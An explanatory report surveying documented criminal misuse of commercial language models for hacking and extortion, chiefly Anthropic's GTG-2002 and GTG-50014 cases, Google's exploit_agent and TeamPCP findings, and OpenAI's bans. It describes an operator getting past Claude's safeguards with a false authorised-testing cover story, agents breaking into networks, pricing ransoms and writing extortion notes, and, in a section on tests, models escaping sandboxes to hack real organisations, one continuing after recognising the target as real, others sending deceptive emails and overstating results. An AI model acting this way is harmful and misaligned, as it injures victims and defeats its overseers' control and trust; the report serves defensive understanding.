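# Criminal misuse of commercial language models for hacking and fraud: the documented cases, their detection and the response

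## What counts as criminal misuse of a commercial language model?

Criminal misuse of a commercial language model means using one to prepare or commit a crime. In hacking and fraud, this ranges from a scammer having a chatbot tidy up a message to software working through corporate accounts for a day and a half with almost no human direction. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to respond to text with text, including working computer code. It is commercial when a company offers it to customers through an app, a coding tool or a programming interface. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

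These companies police more than hacking and fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, also covers influence campaigns, surveillance, weapons work and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers).

A request seldom shows whether a use is criminal. Companies pay security testers to break into their systems, and a tester may ask a model for exactly what a thief would ask, but the tester has the company's permission. One extortionist in Anthropic's cases claimed to have earned legitimate "bug bounties", rewards for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into. The label "criminal" also tends to reflect the judgement of a developer or a security firm rather than a conviction. Anthropic therefore hedges, tying several break-ins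 to people "suspected to be affiliates" of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment.

### Chatbots, programming interfaces and agents

The simplest way to use a model is through a chatbot, where a person types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. A programming interface, or API, lets another program send the requests, and a secret code called an API key identifies the account to bill. Both may use the same model, but software can send far more requests than a person would type. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT45, a hacking group linked to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws.

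An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly running commands or using other tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Companies sell coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for writing and running software. Programmers like them because they no longer have to copy every command back and forth by hand. Someone who has broken into a computer can use an agent to run commands there in the same way.

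A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of tasks. A model by itself returns text and keeps nothing between conversations, so the harness turns the text into actions, stores the results and feeds them back to the model. Claude Code comes with a harness, and attackers also build their own. Anthropic assigns a GTG number to each group or person it catches misusing its models. In the espionage operation it tracks as GTG-10007, the harness saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, while a lead agent assigned work to many others running in parallel. Much of this now takes little engineering, because anyone can download ready-made attack frameworks that do roughly the same job.

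A commercial model normally runs on servers that the provider or a partner controls, so the provider can keep logs, close accounts and run classifiers, which are automated systems that score requests or answers for signs of prohibited use. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it themselves, without an account that could be closed or a provider that can see how they use it.

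This skews the public record. Developers can report only on their own models, and they see only the part of a crime that went through the model, not the phone calls or the payment. They can no longer see a criminal who switches to an open-weight model, and the switch may mean only a small loss in capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

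### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with what the intruder does inside it. Intrusions that criminals carry out for money mostly follow the same steps. The attacker first finds targets, either by choosing a particular company or by searching broadly for weakly protected systems. The attacker then gets in, often with just a working password or access code. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins that Anthropic investigated began with stolen credentials. Once inside, the attacker moves from the first account or machine to others, looking for the systems that hold customer records or money. The attacker then copies data out of the victim's systems, a step called exfiltration.

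The attacker can now demand money. In data extortion, the attacker threatens to publish or sell the stolen data. Ransomware, the more traditional method, locks the victim's files until the victim pays. Some thieves make no demand and instead sell the data or their access to the victim's systems.

A model can help at any of these points. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used Claude Code in every phase, from the search for targets to the ransom notes. Anthropic considers the risk greatest across the whole chain, where attackers can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. It also takes seriously the possibility that models will discover new ways into software, which tends to be the focus of public worry. The late stages are easy to overlook. Criminals have to search a stolen archive for material worth selling or threatening to publish,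 and Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) notes that this doesn't require a purpose-built criminal model, only a capable one, the data and a clear objective.

Fraud may not involve a break-in. In such cases, criminals use the model to write to victims, support a false identity or help forge a document.

### Four degrees of use

Two criminals at the same stage of the same kind of attack can lean on a model to very different extents. Four degrees cover the range:

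- Asking for advice. The person puts questions and does everything else. Forest Blizzard, a group linked to Russia, used OpenAI's services mainly to research satellite communications and radar imaging, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).
- Producing text or code. The person takes away something to use or sell. A criminal with only basic coding skills had Claude write ransomware and sold it to others for $400 to $1,200, a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025).
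- Running commands under a person's direction. The model acts on the victim's systems while somebody steers. The criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in 2025 worked this way.
- Running for hours with little direction. The person sets a goal and comes back for the result. After one ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider, the haul included login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers, collected in about 34 hours, and Anthropic found that agents had done nearly all of the work.

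Google's analysts describe a similar progression, from simple prompting to automation to agents. In one of their examples from 2026, reported in eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, attackers used agents to complete a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

Such cases attract attention out of proportion to their number. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers still most commonly used models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do. Developers choose striking cases to publish, and Anthropic says those in its September 2026 report are not typical misuse.

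The degree describes how a product was used in a particular event, whatever the product can do. If someone opens Claude Code only to ask it one question, that use counts as advice. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, follows the same rule. It uses a scale from "assistant" to "fully autonomous" and rates the authority the system exercised in the event, even if its maker advertises more. In one boundary example, an agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but the rating is only semi-autonomous because the agent was working within a coding task that a user had delegated to it.

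Steering an agent is hard to distinguish from leaving it to run. Someone who sets a goal in the evening and reads the results in the morning has still, in a sense, directed the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, stated that no one had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting a real attack from end to end. It attributed this to agents running irrelevant commands, losing track of where they were and failing to recover from simple errors without help. The September cases include longer unattended stretches than this explanation would suggest, but people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

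Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it, and Anthropic looks for it in speed, scale and depth. A high degree of use does not by itself mean high uplift. A skilled crew might give an agent a whole night's work and gain little except time. The ransomware seller, by contrast, used Claude only to produce code but apparently could not have built working ransomware without it.

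### Criminals, state groups and political hackers

Breaking into someone else's computer is generally a crime whatever the motive. Some people do it for money, state groups mostly do it to gather intelligence, and politically motivated hackers, or hacktivists, do it to expose or damage opponents.

Some state and hacktivist cases are still relevant to ordinary crime because methods spread from one kind of attacker to another. In November 2025 Anthropic documented how a suspected state-sponsored group ran largely autonomous attacks with Claude. By September 2026 it had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. In the spring of 2026 a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media and think-tanks, and kept the campaign going for a month with stolen API keys. An attacker without a political cause could work the same way.

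Investigators also find it harder to tell the groups apart now. They used to treat a sophisticated operation as a sign of a well-funded state. Anthropic no longer considers that reliable, because one person with a model can now sustain a campaign against many victims, which would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. Two of the operators in GTG-10007, which spied on foreign governments, were undergraduates.

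A few schemes belong under both headings. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities. This defrauds the employers, and the wages go to a government under sanctions.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 two developers disclosed intrusions by their own models that no criminal had directed. OpenAI announced on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations.

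The models had been working on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a fictional network to find hidden information. Anthropic had told them in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. When their search led to real companies, the models mostly treated them as part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7, continued even after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. More cases followed in August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that models under test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails.

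These were real intrusions for the organisations affected, but they are not criminal misuse, because nobody set out to rob or extort anyone. They are also a poor guide to what a criminal gets from the commercial product. Developers' safeguards against misuse include trained refusals, automated filters, monitoring and account rules. The models in Anthropic's tests had their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

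### From criminal chatbots to coding agents

Criminals were interested in language models well before agents became useful to them. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* recorded that sellers on underground forums advertised chatbots made for crime from about June 2023. The most famous, WormGPT, appeared that month, supposedly built on an open-weight model, and closed in August after heavy press coverage. Its developer conceded at the time that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Researchers at the security firm Sophos read four criminal forums for *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* and found users dismissing WormGPT, its rival FraudGPT and other imitators as scams. AI was a minor subject on the forums, two of which had fewer than 100 posts about it, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. The researchers found some malware that forum members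 had generated with AI, but none of it looked new or sophisticated. Rapid7 found that by June 2026 most such services were thin layers over commercial models or adapted open-weight ones, and "WormGPT" had become a name that anyone could give a chatbot.

The first reports from model developers date from February 2024, when OpenAI closed the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It had worked with Microsoft, which published a companion piece, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). The groups had mostly looked things up, translated documents and fixed bits of code, and OpenAI judged that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for hacking. That October, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) again covered state-linked hackers, alongside covert influence campaigns in a year of many elections. The February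 assessment did not hold for long. In August 2025, after coding agents had gone on general sale, Anthropic reported that criminals were using models to carry out attacks as well as to ask about them. Its main example was the extortion campaign run with Claude Code. In November Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that attackers had moved past using AI for productivity gains and were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour as it ran.

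## What happened in the 2025 extortion campaign run with Claude Code?

GTG-2002 is Anthropic's label for a criminal who used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and demand money to keep it private. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic counted at least 17 victims in a single month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. A defence contractor and a financial institution also lost data. Ransom demands, payable in Bitcoin, started at about $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

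Some of the 17 organisations may have had nothing stolen. Anthropic wrote in its report that the operation was "potentially affecting" that many, and in a shorter post published with the report that the criminal had "targeted" them.

### From the search for targets to the theft

The operator did much of their own work before the first break-in, by writing a file of standing instructions that Claude Code could consult throughout the job. Programmers normally use this file to explain their project and preferences. The operator filled it with preferred methods of attack and rules for ranking targets. It also contained a cover story about authorised security testing, which got the operator past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic describes the file as only a guide, and Claude still worked out how to get into each network and what to take.

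Two Anthropic investigators discussed the case in a video, *Threat Intelligence: How Anthropic stops AI cybercrime*, which has a transcript on Hugging Face. One of them, Alex Moix, said the operator had also told Claude to use whatever else it knew and to keep trying until it succeeded.

The operator targeted organisations with a certain type of VPN, a system that lets staff connect to an internal network from outside, if the operator had login details for it or thought they could guess them. Claude Code scanned thousands of these entry points around the world, picked out the weak ones and sorted the results by country and technology. The operator did not choose targets by industry, so the victims included both a church and a defence contractor.

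The operator still chose among the results. Anthropic published simulated versions of the session records, which illustrate what its investigators found without reproducing the criminal's files. In one, the operator has Claude connect to several entry points and find out who owns them, abandons a number of companies and settles on a government financial institution.

Once inside a network, Claude Code looked for the important systems and collected more login details. It also advised the operator during the break-in on how to reach further into the network. Moix said in the video that the operator "would gently nudge Claude" but that Claude was, in effect, the one at the keyboard. After finishing with one victim, Claude moved on to the next, again with some steering from the operator.

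The operator also wanted tools that the victims' security software would not recognise. Claude Code altered an existing tool and wrote another from scratch. When the first attempts at disguise failed, it came up with alternatives.

The operator let Claude decide which data to copy. At the church, it searched for computers belonging to administrators and financial staff, and found information about members and donors. Across the campaign, the stolen data included social security numbers, bank details, patient information and defence documents under US export controls. Claude Code extracted thousands of individual records and organised them for the operator to make money from.

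### Setting the price and writing the notes

The operator then asked Claude to analyse the data it had collected and devise an extortion scheme. Claude used the victim's financial records to work out how much to demand, and estimated what the data would sell for on criminal markets. For the church, it picked out the donor records. The plan was to threaten to reveal who gave money and how much, on the reasoning that the church would pay to protect its parishioners.

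Claude also wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which set out several ways to make money from each victim. The simulated example concerns an organisation funded partly by donations. It lists the organisation's budget, cash, endowment, salaries and donors, then compares four options: demanding money from the organisation, selling the data, blackmailing major donors one by one, or combining all three. The plan includes an estimate of the direct demand's chance of success and a recommendation to try it first.

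Claude Code put exact financial figures and employee numbers in the ransom notes, which appeared on the victims' own computers, and matched the threats to the regulations of each victim's industry. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay before penalties began to rise. A simulated note to a defence manufacturer threatens to inform export-control agencies, customers, competitors and the press, and presents the demand as a fraction of what the company stands to lose. Anthropic does not say whether the operator changed the sums or the wording before the notes went out.

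### Why steal the data instead of encrypting it?

Anthropic gives no reason for the operator's choice. The operator probably could have obtained ransomware, since another criminal in the same report had Claude write some to sell. One of the simulated session records lists encrypting the victim's whole infrastructure as something the operator's access made possible.

The stages above suggest some reasons why data theft suited this way of working better than ransomware. Ransomware makes money by stopping the victim's work. The attacker has to get it running on enough machines to do harm, deal with any backups and provide a way to recover the files after payment, none of which requires knowing much about what the files contain. The strength of a threat to publish data depends on how damaging the data is, so somebody has to read it. One person with many victims in a month would have to go through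 accounts, contracts and personnel files from unfamiliar industries, and find out which regulator each victim had reason to fear. A language model can do this reading quickly, and the operator needed no specialists.

If a victim refused to pay, the operator could also sell the stolen data or demand money from the people named in it, whereas only the owner of an encrypted server has a reason to pay a ransom for it.

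Victims of data extortion have less reason to pay, though, because they can keep working and have only the thief's word that the copies will be deleted after payment. The short deadlines and tailored threats would have partly made up for this, and Claude could produce them for every victim.

### What does "vibe hacking" mean?

Anthropic presented the case under the heading "vibe hacking", a play on "vibe coding", which the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes vibe coding as building software by telling a model what to make and trying out the result without looking at the code. Anthropic uses "vibe hacking" for operations on a victim's network in which a person gives instructions in ordinary language and a coding agent does the technical work.

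Anthropic credits the phrase "vibe hacking" to security researchers, and it appeared in the press before Anthropic's report came out. Dozier's *What do you think about this???* (2025), a mailing-list post dated June 4, shares a WIRED article with the phrase in its headline. The article's subheading describes hackers using AI to generate code at scale, which is closer to vibe coding than to what the operator of GTG-2002 did.

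The phrase is also a little misleading, because it suggests an amateur, but this operator supplied a detailed guide to attacking a network. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, also spoke of a "sophisticated actor" in remarks about the case to The Verge, which OODA Loop reprinted.

### What was new about the case

Four months earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) had described cases in which people used the model to build hacking tools. One person was improving tools for collecting leaked passwords to security cameras. Another, a novice, used Claude to write malware well beyond their own ability. Anthropic could not confirm that either person had used the results.

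In GTG-2002, the model wrote tools, worked inside the networks of real victims and made business decisions, including how much money to demand. Claude had a more limited role in another case from the same August report. An apparently Chinese attacker used it throughout a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases, but mainly for advice, programming and analysis.

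Anthropic wrote in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) that the extortionist's scheme would previously have needed "an entire team of people". This is plausible given the number of victims, but it is the investigators' judgement, and they offer no comparison with a similar campaign carried out by hand.

Anthropic's statements about the operator's share of the work are harder to reconcile. Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) said that humans in the extortion campaign had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". That report presented a newer case as an escalation, so Anthropic had a reason to stress the human role in the older one. The two descriptions are compatible if Klein meant that Claude carried out the steps and the report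 meant that a person directed it. Anthropic estimated how much of the work the model had done in the newer case but published no such estimate for GTG-2002.

Few attackers seem to have used Claude this way even afterwards. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. People used models to develop tools, mostly malware, on 69% of these accounts, but used them to move between systems inside a victim's network on only 54 (6.5%). The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so these percentages may not hold for everyone Anthropic banned.

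### What Anthropic did

Anthropic found the operator through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning that its investigators went looking for misuse. It banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. It then began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and a second detection method, so that its standard enforcement would catch similar behaviour. This suggests standard enforcement had not been enough in this case.

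The shorter post describes the classifier as already developed. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* noted that Anthropic did not explain how the other method works.

Anthropic also shared technical indicators with partners and authorities. Its investigators said in the video that these include internet and email addresses, which other companies can use to find and remove the same person on their own platforms. Neither the report nor the post mentions telling the victims. In the November case, by contrast, Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations where appropriate.

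### What is still not public

Anthropic did not name the victims or their countries. It also did not say whether anyone paid, so there is no way to tell what the campaign earned or whether Claude set the demands at a level victims would accept.

The operator also remains unidentified. In the simulated instructions, the user asks for replies in Russian, but Anthropic draws no conclusion from this about where the person lived or whom they worked with.

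Little is known about how well Claude performed. Anthropic does not name the model behind Claude Code and, apart from the failed disguises, reports hardly any mistakes. In the November case, Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work. If it did the same here, the extortionist would have had to spend time checking its claims, and the campaign would have run less smoothly than the August account suggests.

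The length of the campaign is also unclear. Anthropic's August report gives only one time span, "just the last month", for the 17 or more organisations, and does not say when the operator started or how long they worked before anyone noticed. The Hacker News (2025) places the operation in July 2025, while Anthropic's November report dates the discovery to June. If June is right, the operator was active before July.

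## Which criminal intrusions have model developers reported since?

On September 10, 2026, about a year after describing the GTG-2002 extortion campaign, Anthropic published a much longer set of cases. The two most relevant to criminal hacking are GTG-50014, a series of data thefts by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, and GTG-50029, the work of a lone political hacker. A third intruder, GTG-50020, moved from stealing hotel-booking data to searching for AI companies' API keys.

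Anthropic says the hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but not which model was used in each. It found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Google and OpenAI have also published new threat reports, but they choose their cases differently.

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

GTG-50014 covers several clusters of activity. The people behind them had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to the same operation.

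The affiliates needed a steady supply of working credentials. They phoned and emailed employees to trick them into giving access, and they searched for passwords and access keys that companies had exposed by accident. One French-speaking operator's software downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left inside. A second program collected access tokens for GitHub accounts. Most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to this operator began with credentials that these two programs found. The operator also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, branded as a site of the French national police.

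Another affiliate specialised in companies that hold other companies' data. After breaking into a provider of online business software, the affiliate stole data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's clients. The affiliate then copied a store of login tokens, taking more than 2,100 sets from over 40 corporate customers in the 34-hour run that agents carried out almost alone. A login token shows a service that somebody has already signed in, so a thief can often use it in place of a password.

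The 34 hours seem to apply to the tokens, not to the theft from all 200 clients. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also applies the figure to the tokens. Anthropic does not say how many of the tokens still worked when the affiliate took them, or whether the affiliate later used them.

Software providers are attractive targets because one break-in can expose hundreds of customer organisations. Holding those customers' data also strengthens the attacker's threat against the provider. According to Anthropic, such attackers often threaten to leak or sell the customers' data along with the provider's own. In a breach of another software vendor, the attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations.

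Some of the break-ins were very fast. One went from a single token stolen from a developer to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, at a business software company, the attackers began stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. A security team that reviews its alerts the next morning would have been too late to prevent either.

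The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. They then put the material on a public website to pressure the company into paying. At an airline, they got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic does not say that they copied them all. They also claimed they could change the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic does not report that they ever did so.

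### What the agents did and what people kept for themselves

An affiliate typically gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen credential could open or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The agent then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran its own scripts, summarised the results and kept going until it had finished. Anthropic compares this to the "vibe hacking" of the year before. It says the operator often did not understand the victim's systems or know where the valuable information was, and left those details to the model.

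The model did more of the work in some break-ins than in others. In the theft from thousands of client organisations, Claude seems to have acted more like a skilled assistant. The attacker used it to understand the vendor's programming interfaces, obtain tokens with wider access and build tools for copying data in bulk. Anthropic says Claude sped up the reconnaissance and made the exfiltration possible. It does not say that agents did nearly all of the work, which is how it describes the token theft.

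People still made the business decisions. They chose targets and reviewed the stolen data, as in Anthropic's other hacking cases, and decided how to make money from it, whether through extortion, selling the data, selling access, or stealing directly from accounts. In GTG-2002, Claude had helped work out the ransom demands and had written the notes. Anthropic reports nothing comparable for the affiliates, so the later case is more automated on the technical side but not in every respect.

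How much the affiliates gained is harder to determine. Anthropic argues that AI has increased the scale and severity of an existing kind of crime, and the three-hour and 34-hour figures are consistent with that. However, ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale, and Anthropic gives no times for similar break-ins by the same people without a model. Some of the speed could also come from the stolen credentials, since an intruder with a valid key has far fewer defenses to get past.

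Anthropic banned the accounts, added measures to detect the same people if they returned, and contacted authorities, industry partners and, this time, victims.

### The political hacker

GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, used stolen API keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, and against companies that supply them with software. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14 of them.

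The hacker used Claude from the search for targets to the publication of the results. He or she ran a framework in which several agents examined targets, reviewed code and checked findings produced by different AI models. Claude also helped develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The attack worked against at least four sites.

The hacker took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of database copies, including records of party members and donors, student applications (some from minors) and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. From one platform for managing political campaigns, the hacker took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. At a media outlet, the hacker planted code that profiled thousands of readers' browsers while looking for the login sessions of editorial staff. The hacker also tampered with one victim's backups,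 so restoring the site would probably have let the hacker back in.

The most harmful product may have been a searchable database of people tied to one political movement, which Anthropic does not name. The hacker built it with Claude's help, combining the newly stolen material with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, including national health identifiers and information from breaches of justice systems. The hacker published the database on the dark web, where visitors could search for a person by name, and posted the stolen archives for each victim on a separate leak site.

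Someone whose name appears in one leaked file is fairly hard to find. The database made such people easier to find by matching names, phone numbers and identity numbers across many leaks. Such matching is ordinary software engineering, so requests for help with it may not look criminal. Closing the hacker's account does not remove copies of the data that are already public.

Anthropic gives this case as an example of one person matching a well-resourced team. But it does not establish how skilled the person was beforehand, and someone who builds custom scanning tools and exploits an undocumented flaw may not have been a beginner. The search engine is better evidence of uplift, because even a hacker skilled at breaking in would have needed a lot of time to build it alone without the model.

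### Google's cases, with and without Gemini

Google's reports are broader because they draw not only on the use of Gemini but also on Google Threat Intelligence Group's own research and on investigations by Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in. Some of the cases therefore involve other developers' models, or models that Google could not identify.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still mainly described productivity gains for attackers in finding targets, deceiving people and writing malware. In May it reported a more unusual case, in which well-known criminal groups together planned a mass attack on a popular system administration tool, using a flaw unknown to the tool's maker. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password skip the second step of the login.

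Google Threat Intelligence Group believed with high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to find the flaw and write the program that exploited it. It based this on the program's code, which contained many tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score, and was laid out like a textbook example. Google did not think the model was Gemini, and it did not name another. It informed the maker of the flawed tool and believes it may have stopped the planned attack before it began. There are no known victims.

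Stylistic evidence of this kind is good evidence that a model wrote some of the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a contradiction in the software's logic, which language models are relatively good at noticing and conventional scanning tools tend to miss.

PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones first identified by the security firm ESET, uses Gemini to operate the victim's phone. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and uses the answer to determine where to tap or swipe. Google identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. ESET found the program using Gemini for a narrow purpose, to keep itself open on the phone. Google found that the design could support many other tasks, since the operator can supply a new goal each time. Google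 disabled the assets connected with the program and found no apps containing it in its official store. In its account, Google names no operators or victims, so PROMPTSPY is a malware case but not clearly a criminal intrusion.

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the six-hour credential theft. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, which has been tampering with public libraries of software components since March 2026. TeamPCP planned, built and ran the campaign with an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. Google did not name the chatbot.

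The attack started inside one organisation's cloud systems, which TeamPCP had already broken into. CyberInsider reports that the agents managed the scans and fixed errors without constant human input, and that the campaign collected thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. Because the traffic came from the victim's cloud, defenders elsewhere could easily mistake it for normal activity. Google considered the attack significant because of how quickly and independently the agents combined existing techniques.

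At that point, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully automatic process to find and exploit unknown flaws in real targets. On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported something close. Investigators had found an exposed server with a system of several agents, which they called exploit_agent. When a software maker released a security fix, the system identified the flaw it had repaired, wrote an attack and launched it at sites that had not yet updated. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the system was connected to several leading models as well as models running locally. Google did not name the models.

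The server held data stolen from victims, and the targets appeared to be French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack with no human involved at any stage, but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting flaws. Somebody had to build the system, supply the API keys and, presumably, decide what to do with the stolen data. The September reservation technically stands, because it concerned flaws that nobody had fixed yet, and exploit_agent worked from published fixes.

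Google said only that the operators used Russian, which it inferred from comments in the code. Their motive is unclear. Google did find that some of the attackers experimenting with ready-made agent frameworks were financially motivated. The FBI issued an alert about one of these frameworks, ARTEX, on November 13. According to Markovic, the FBI warned that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, health care, energy and other sectors. The frameworks work quickly but leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect.

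### OpenAI's and Microsoft's reports

OpenAI's criminal hacking cases are mostly older and smaller. In June 2025 it banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to a Russian-speaking malware developer. According to OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), the developer used ChatGPT to improve malware for Windows, fix code in several programming languages and set up the servers that would control infected machines. The developer hid the malware in a tool for video gamers. They were a competent programmer who already knew Windows well, unlike the novice in Anthropic's ransomware case.

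That October, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described attackers who added AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it. A hacking case and a scam network apparently based in Cambodia both fitted this pattern, as the users were trying to make their work more efficient and less prone to error. OpenAI also banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had sought help with phishing. It noted that attackers increasingly seemed to use several companies' models together, in which case each developer sees only some of the work.

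The 2026 reports cover other subjects. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, cover scams, covert influence campaigns and one case of "virtual targeting", but no criminal intrusions. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. The August and September headlines on OpenAI's *Security* news page are about a distillation campaign, products for defenders and the break-ins during tests.

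Criminals may still be using ChatGPT or Codex for break-ins, despite the gap in OpenAI's reporting. An intrusion may be under investigation, or OpenAI may have considered it less important than an influence campaign. Because of this gap, the public picture of criminals using agents relies heavily on Claude, whose developer has published the most detailed cases.

In the September 2026 cases, Microsoft's reporting concerns espionage. Anthropic notes that in July, Microsoft Threat Intelligence had described, under the name CaptiveCrunch, how one Russian-linked group stole data and delivered malware. Anthropic tracks the group as GTG-20006, so anyone adding up cases across companies could easily count the same activity twice.

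### What does each company count as a case?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ in what they count as a case. Anthropic's cases start with people using Claude, and one GTG number can cover a single hacker, as with GTG-50029, or several affiliates and many separate victims, as with GTG-50014. OpenAI's cases also start with accounts on its own service, but a case may involve only attempts to write malware, with no known break-in. Google counts attackers, malicious programs and attack systems, whether or not they used Gemini.

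These choices affect what each company can prove. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what users asked their models to do, which is strong evidence of the model's role, but they may not see what happened to the victim. Google can start with evidence from a victim's network or a criminal's server and look for signs that a model was used, though it sometimes cannot tell which one. The number of cases a company reports is therefore a poor measure of how often criminals misuse its products.

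| Date | Actor | Model | Victims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported June 2025 | Russian-speaking malware developer | OpenAI models, through ChatGPT | No number given | OpenAI banned the accounts |
| December 2025 to August 2026 (period of the report) | GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude | Several companies; about 200 clients of one provider and thousands of another's | Data theft and extortion; Anthropic banned the accounts |
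| Spring 2026 | GTG-50029, lone hacktivist | Claude | At least 14 of 42 tracked entities entered | Stolen data and a searchable database published |
| Reported May 2026 | Criminal groups planning a mass attack | Unidentified, probably not Gemini | None known | Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented the attack |
| Reported May 2026 | Unnamed operators of PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None named | Google disabled the associated assets |
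| Second quarter of 2026 | TeamPCP | Unnamed coding chatbot | One organisation's cloud; owners of thousands of credentials | Mass credential theft in under six hours |
| Reported November 2026 | Russian-speaking operators of exploit_agent | Several unnamed commercial and local models | French websites apparently targeted | Investigators found stolen data on an exposed server |

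## What have outside investigators found on attackers' own servers?

Google's investigators learned about exploit_agent because its operators had left a server open to the internet. Other security firms have made similar discoveries, which provide some of the most detailed evidence of how criminals use language models.

When attackers run an agent on their own server, it leaves a lot of text there. Claude Code keeps a history of its sessions, and some attackers also have the agent write notes so that it can resume the work later. If the attacker sets up the server carelessly, these files sit in what investigators call an open directory, a folder that anyone who finds the server can browse.

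Investigators often find open directories by following other traces. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes a search that began with servers known to control one piece of malware. In June 2026, the search led to a folder with victims' source code, attack scripts and logs from a campaign against government and financial systems in four countries. The operators may have been working for a state, but the same method also works for finding criminals' servers. The investigators notified the affected organisations and national response teams on July 6 and waited a week before publishing.

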